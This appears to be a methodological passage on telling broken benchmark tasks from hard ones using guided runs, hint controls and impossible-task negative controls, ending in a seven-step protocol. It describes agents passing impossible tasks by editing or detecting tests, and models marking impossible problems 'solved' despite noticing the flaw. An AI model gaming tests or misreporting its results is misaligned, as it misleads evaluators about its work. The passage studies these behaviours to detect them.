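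A designer's own set-up can add faults. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatically generated graders, ran the reference solutions of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks in its own environment. The solutions failed their own tests on 22 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more, and one environment did not build. Half of the tasks were unusable in that set-up, although they may work elsewhere.

How strongly a guided failure suggests that a task is broken depends mainly on how well the model uses hints. The next table keeps the 30% and 5% from the first example and changes only the share of sound tasks that the model solves with guidance.

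| Sound tasks solved with guidance | Chance broken after a solve | Chance broken after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 34% |
| 70% | 3% | 58% |
| 95% | 2% | 89% |

If a model solves only 20% of sound tasks with help, its failure on a task is almost no evidence that the task is broken. The best original agent in RExBench succeeded in 43% of attempts with step-by-step hints. If that were its success rate on sound tasks, a failure would raise the chance that a task is broken from 30% to only 42%.

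Testing a second model helps tell broken tasks from hard ones. If two models each solve 70% of sound tasks with guidance and fail independently, failures by both raise the chance that a task is broken to 81%. Real models tend to fail the same tasks, so the true figure would be lower.

### What a run of failures rules out

If p is an agent's chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper limit:

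p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 45% for 5 attempts, 17% for 16 and 10% for 30. Getting it below 5% takes 59 attempts, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

In RExBench, an agent that failed all five attempts at a task with a given hint could still have had a success rate of up to 45% with that hint. Two tasks went unsolved in 210 attempts each, which limits the average success rate on each task, across all agents and hint levels, to 1.4%. A single agent's success rate could be higher, up to 18% averaged over its hint levels, because each agent made only 15 of the 210 attempts.

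Having few attempts is a bigger problem when results vary widely. In Memphis, when Opus had no hint, differences between repeated trials on the same seed accounted for 88% of the variance in its lamp counts, so a single trial per seed would have been weak evidence of which seeds were difficult.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful when every attempt uses the same misleading hint. It also can't rule out a success rate of zero, the rate for a broken task, however many attempts fail. More failures therefore show that a task isn't easy for that agent, but they can't distinguish a very hard task from a broken one.

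### Passes without a solution

The 5% in the example is the rate at which an agent passes broken tasks anyway. Designers can estimate part of this rate with deliberately impossible tasks. They change a working task's tests to contradict its instruction, so an agent that follows the instruction will fail. Any pass must come from a shortcut, such as editing the tests or writing code that detects them.

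These impossible tasks serve as a negative control for guided runs. The designer gives the agent the hint written for the original task and counts how often the grader accepts the result. If the agent passes none of 30 tasks in one attempt each, the formula above gives an upper bound of 10% on its rate of passing by shortcuts. Using a shortcut rate of 10% instead of 5% in the first example would raise the chance that a solved task is broken from 3% to 6%.

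The rate of shortcuts on impossible tasks may overstate the rate on ordinary ones, because an agent might use shortcuts more often when honest work keeps failing. The control also can't detect a hint that reveals an undisclosed requirement. Someone still has to read the records of the successful guided runs.

A grader can also accept wrong work when nobody is cheating. *Veritas* made altered copies of reference solutions, for example by removing a field or a record from the result. On the 33 usable Terminal-Bench tasks, 44 of the 133 altered copies passed the official tests. Of those, 34 still met every requirement of the task, so the tests wrongly accepted ten.

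An agent's report that it solved a task is even weaker evidence. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid problem and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down. By calculation, the left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that puts that end 2.84 mm lower.

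Three recent models gave 90 replies to the impossible problems and failed to reject the problem in 12. In 11 of those 12, the model described the flaw and answered a corrected problem but still marked the original as "solved", so anyone who read only the status would have counted the reply as a solution. AI raters judged whether each reply described the flaw, and numerical checks showed which problem its answer fitted.

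The replies also suggest an easy way to find broken tasks. Thirteen of the 14 models named the planted flaw in 275 of the 279 cases where they rejected an impossible problem. When every attempt at a task fails, a designer could therefore search the records for complaints that the instruction contradicts itself. Complaints from weak models need more care. The remaining model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, each time only because the calculation was hard to do by hand. The method also can't find a fault visible only in hidden tests.

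Asking models to look for flaws changes how they work. Yang and Wang retested four models after replacing the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking them to explain any defect. Three models rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three solved fewer of the valid ones. Designers who want models to report flaws should collect those reports in separate runs, because asking for them in a guided variant would mix the effect of the request with the effect of the guidance.

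### Good hints, bad hints and the solvers that trust them

A model may fail a guided task because the hint is bad. *Thinking Outside the Box* measured the effect of guidance quality by changing only the plan given to the model and keeping the model, task, environment and grader the same. A separate model used information available to any solver to write a useful plan for each task, along with a plausible but misleading one. The plans were separately screened for leaked answers, then frozen so that every model received the same versions.

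The tests covered three leading models on four benchmarks, in mathematics, coding, web search and office tools. Useful plans raised the score in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, while misleading plans lowered it in all 12, by 2.3 to 43.3 percentage points. In mathematics, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 76.7% without a plan, 83.3% with a useful one and 33.3% with a misleading one.

Those plans were deliberately misleading, so they show how much harm a bad hint can do rather than how much a typical one does. Honest mistakes are usually smaller, like the wrongly described learning rate in one speedrunning hint. Still, the models often followed a plan even when it kept them from solving a problem they could solve alone. A designer's mistaken plan could therefore make a model fail repeatedly at a sound task it would otherwise sometimes solve.

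Even a useful plan can lower a score. On the coding benchmark, Gemini scored 60.0% unaided, 53.3% with the full plan, and 60.0% with only the plan's opening steps. Judging by the percentages, the set probably had about 30 tasks, so the drop would be only two tasks and could be chance.

The opening steps alone did at least as well as the full plan in 9 of the 12 combinations. When misleading steps followed the opening ones, the score was lower than with the opening steps alone in 10 of the 12. So if a designer knows how an all-fail task should begin but is unsure about the rest, it seems safer to end the plan early than to guess the later steps.

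The choice of solver also affects what a guided solve rate shows. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to succeed despite misleading plans. Before training, a useful plan raised its score on a mathematics competition from 66.7% to 80.0%. After the first stage of training, its unaided score was 73.3%, and a useful plan lowered it to 70.0%. A second stage, which rewarded correct answers, restored some of the benefit. A model that has learned to rely less on guidance may be a safer assistant in some settings, but its failures with a hint are weaker evidence about the task.

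### When one hint removes only one obstacle

A correct hint can also fail to help because the task contains another obstacle. Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent's First Day*, put agents in a simulated office as interns. In one task, GPT-4o had to read a map of where potential customers live and then choose advertising channels that would reach the most people within a budget. The score was the share of checks its work passed.

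Without help, GPT-4o scored 0.31. The researchers then tried two hints, separately and together:

| Hint | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| The correct figures for where customers live | 0.62 |
| Advice to treat the choice as a knapsack problem, a standard method for picking the best items within a budget | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.00 |

GPT-4o still chose the channels badly when given only the figures, and when given only the method, it applied the right method to figures it had misread from the map. A strict solve rate counts only perfect work, so either hint alone would have appeared to do nothing. A designer who tried only one of them might have suspected the grader was at fault, but the combined hint shows that every check can pass.

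Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o cumulative hints for planning a team event. The score rose from 0.17 to 0.72 when they supplied the valid dates and the data files, then stayed there when they explained how to use the data and when they described the whole strategy. They conclude that the remaining problem was inaccurate calculation. That is plausible, but a check that rejected correct values would also hold the score at 0.72. Running a known correct plan through the grader would distinguish the two explanations.

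Each example covers one model and one task, so the scores may not generalise. The comparison still shows why a designer needs a condition with all the hints, because testing each hint alone can miss a task that needs two of them. Testing only the full set, however, can't show which hint mattered.

### Help that matters for some tools and not others

An average over a whole benchmark can hide where hints matter. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MatToolBench*, tested agents on software that materials scientists use, from desktop programs to online databases. The standard instructions include hints about how each tool works. The researchers removed those hints for two models, with these results on 20 tasks per tool:

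| Tool | Model | Solved with hints | Solved without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADE, for X-ray diffraction data | Doubao-seed-1-8 | 5 | 1 |
| DigitalMicrograph, for microscope images | Doubao-seed-1-8 | 4 | 0 |
| Materials Project database | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0 |
| OPTIMADE, a shared way to query databases | Doubao-seed-1-8 | 14 | 14 |
| OPTIMADE | GPT-5.4 | 17 | 15 |

Wu and colleagues think the models already knew OPTIMADE's standard query language from training, whereas the Materials Project requires a specialised code library whose conventions change. The grading may also explain the difference, because a lenient grader leaves less room for hints to help. The OPTIMADE grader accepts any valid query that saves valid values, since different databases return different results, while the Materials Project grader requires the values to match a reference.

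At startup, the desktop program JADE opens a dialogue box that prevents the agent from loading its file. The other desktop program, DigitalMicrograph, starts with a floating panel that can cover the name of the imported file and disrupt the check that the import worked. The benchmark grades desktop tasks partly by reading text from the screen, so if the panel hides the name from the grader, an agent could import the right file and still fail. A hint about the panel would then help the agent satisfy the grader as well as use the program, and the higher score with hints would be weaker evidence that the task is fair.

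A comparison can easily change more than the hint, as happened with Origin, a third desktop program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the required figure in 9 of 16 tasks with a template script and a hint, in 8 with the hint alone and in 3 with neither. In the last condition, the environment also stopped opening the code editor at the start. The fall from 8 to 3 may therefore come from removing the hint, not opening the editor, or both.

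### Tracing each requirement

The worst error in the probability example came from hints that stated requirements the task did not disclose. Preventing that error requires recording where a solver could learn each thing the grader checks.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, built this into how they generate tasks. Their system starts with a working task, lengthens its reference solution, and updates the grader and instruction to match. Before making these changes, it writes a plan listing what the grader will check and what the agent can learn from the instruction or the files. It rejects any plan that puts required information only in the hidden tests. The finished task must pass a reference run in a fresh environment ("oracle validity") and be fair ("contract validity").

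After 15 rounds, the system had produced 37,484 tasks at about $0.05 each, with no human authors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of the tested tasks from the first round within four attempts, but only 2.5% of those from the last. Li and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the tasks became harder. The reference solutions all pass, so each task can be solved in at least one way.

Fairness is less certain. Over the 15 rounds, the median solution grew to 5.6 times its original length, while the instructions grew to only 1.4 times theirs. The agents may have had to work out more from the files, as intended, or the instructions may have left out more of what the graders check. Guided runs on a sample from the last round would help distinguish these possibilities if someone traced each fact in the hints to the original materials.

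### A protocol for guided runs

The steps below combine the controls from these cases. Each addresses a specific way in which a guided solve rate can mislead.

1. **Check the task in the environment where the guided runs will take place.** Run the reference solution several times and submit an empty answer. Buchanan and colleagues also raised memory and disk limits so that the reference solution had at least 1.5 times what it needed, which leaves room for solutions that use more.

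2. **Write the hints in advance and freeze them.** Ahmed and Khalil revised their hint around one model's mistakes, and the other model gained less from it. If a designer does revise a hint after seeing failures, a later solve is still evidence that the task can be done, but the size of the gain no longer measures how much help an arbitrary model needs.

3. **Vary one kind of information at a time, then combine them.** With two kinds of information, this means four conditions: neither, each one alone and both. The model's budget, tools and starting environment should stay the same throughout.

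4. **Trace every fact in each hint to the original task.** A second person should note the file, command or sentence from which an unguided solver could learn it. A fact with no such source is a repair and belongs in the instruction.

5. **Test several models and make several attempts.** At least one model should have shown, on tasks already known to work, that it can use this kind of hint. With two models and five attempts per condition, each task gets 30 guided attempts, and 30 failures limit the average success rate to 10%. For 20 tasks and all four conditions, that makes 800 attempts, or roughly $2,900 at the average spending per trial in the Terminal-Bench record.

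6. **Include impossible controls.** Give the same models the same kinds of hint on tasks whose tests contradict the instruction. Read the records of any passes, and look for the same shortcuts in the successful runs on ordinary tasks.

7. **Report the results for each task.** List the successes and attempts for every model and hint, including the failures. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend publishing the evidence behind each all-fail task as well, including the reference and empty runs, any infrastructure failures, the checks on the grader and the doubts that remain. Readers can then see which zeros a guided run explained and which tasks still need a human solver or a repair.
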